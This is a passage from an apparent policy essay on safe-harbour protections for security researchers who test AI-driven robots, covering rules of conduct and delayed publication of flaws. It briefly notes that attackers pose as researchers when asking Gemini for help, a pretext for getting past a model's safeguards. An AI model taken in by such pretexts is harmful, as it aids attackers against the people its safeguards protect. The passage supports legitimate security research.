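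Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers, as some already do when they ask Gemini for help. A safe harbour can address this by protecting only researchers who follow rules of conduct, such as testing only robots they own, keeping people out of the robots' reach and reporting any flaws they find. Terms of service would not deter someone planning an attack anyway.

Publication is the harder issue for a robot maker. A company might be willing to authorise testing on condition that nothing is published without its consent, but it could then withhold consent indefinitely to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. A safe harbour for robot research would need to let researchers publish at least a warning after a fixed time, with a longer wait for working code if the fix requires changing machines already in use.
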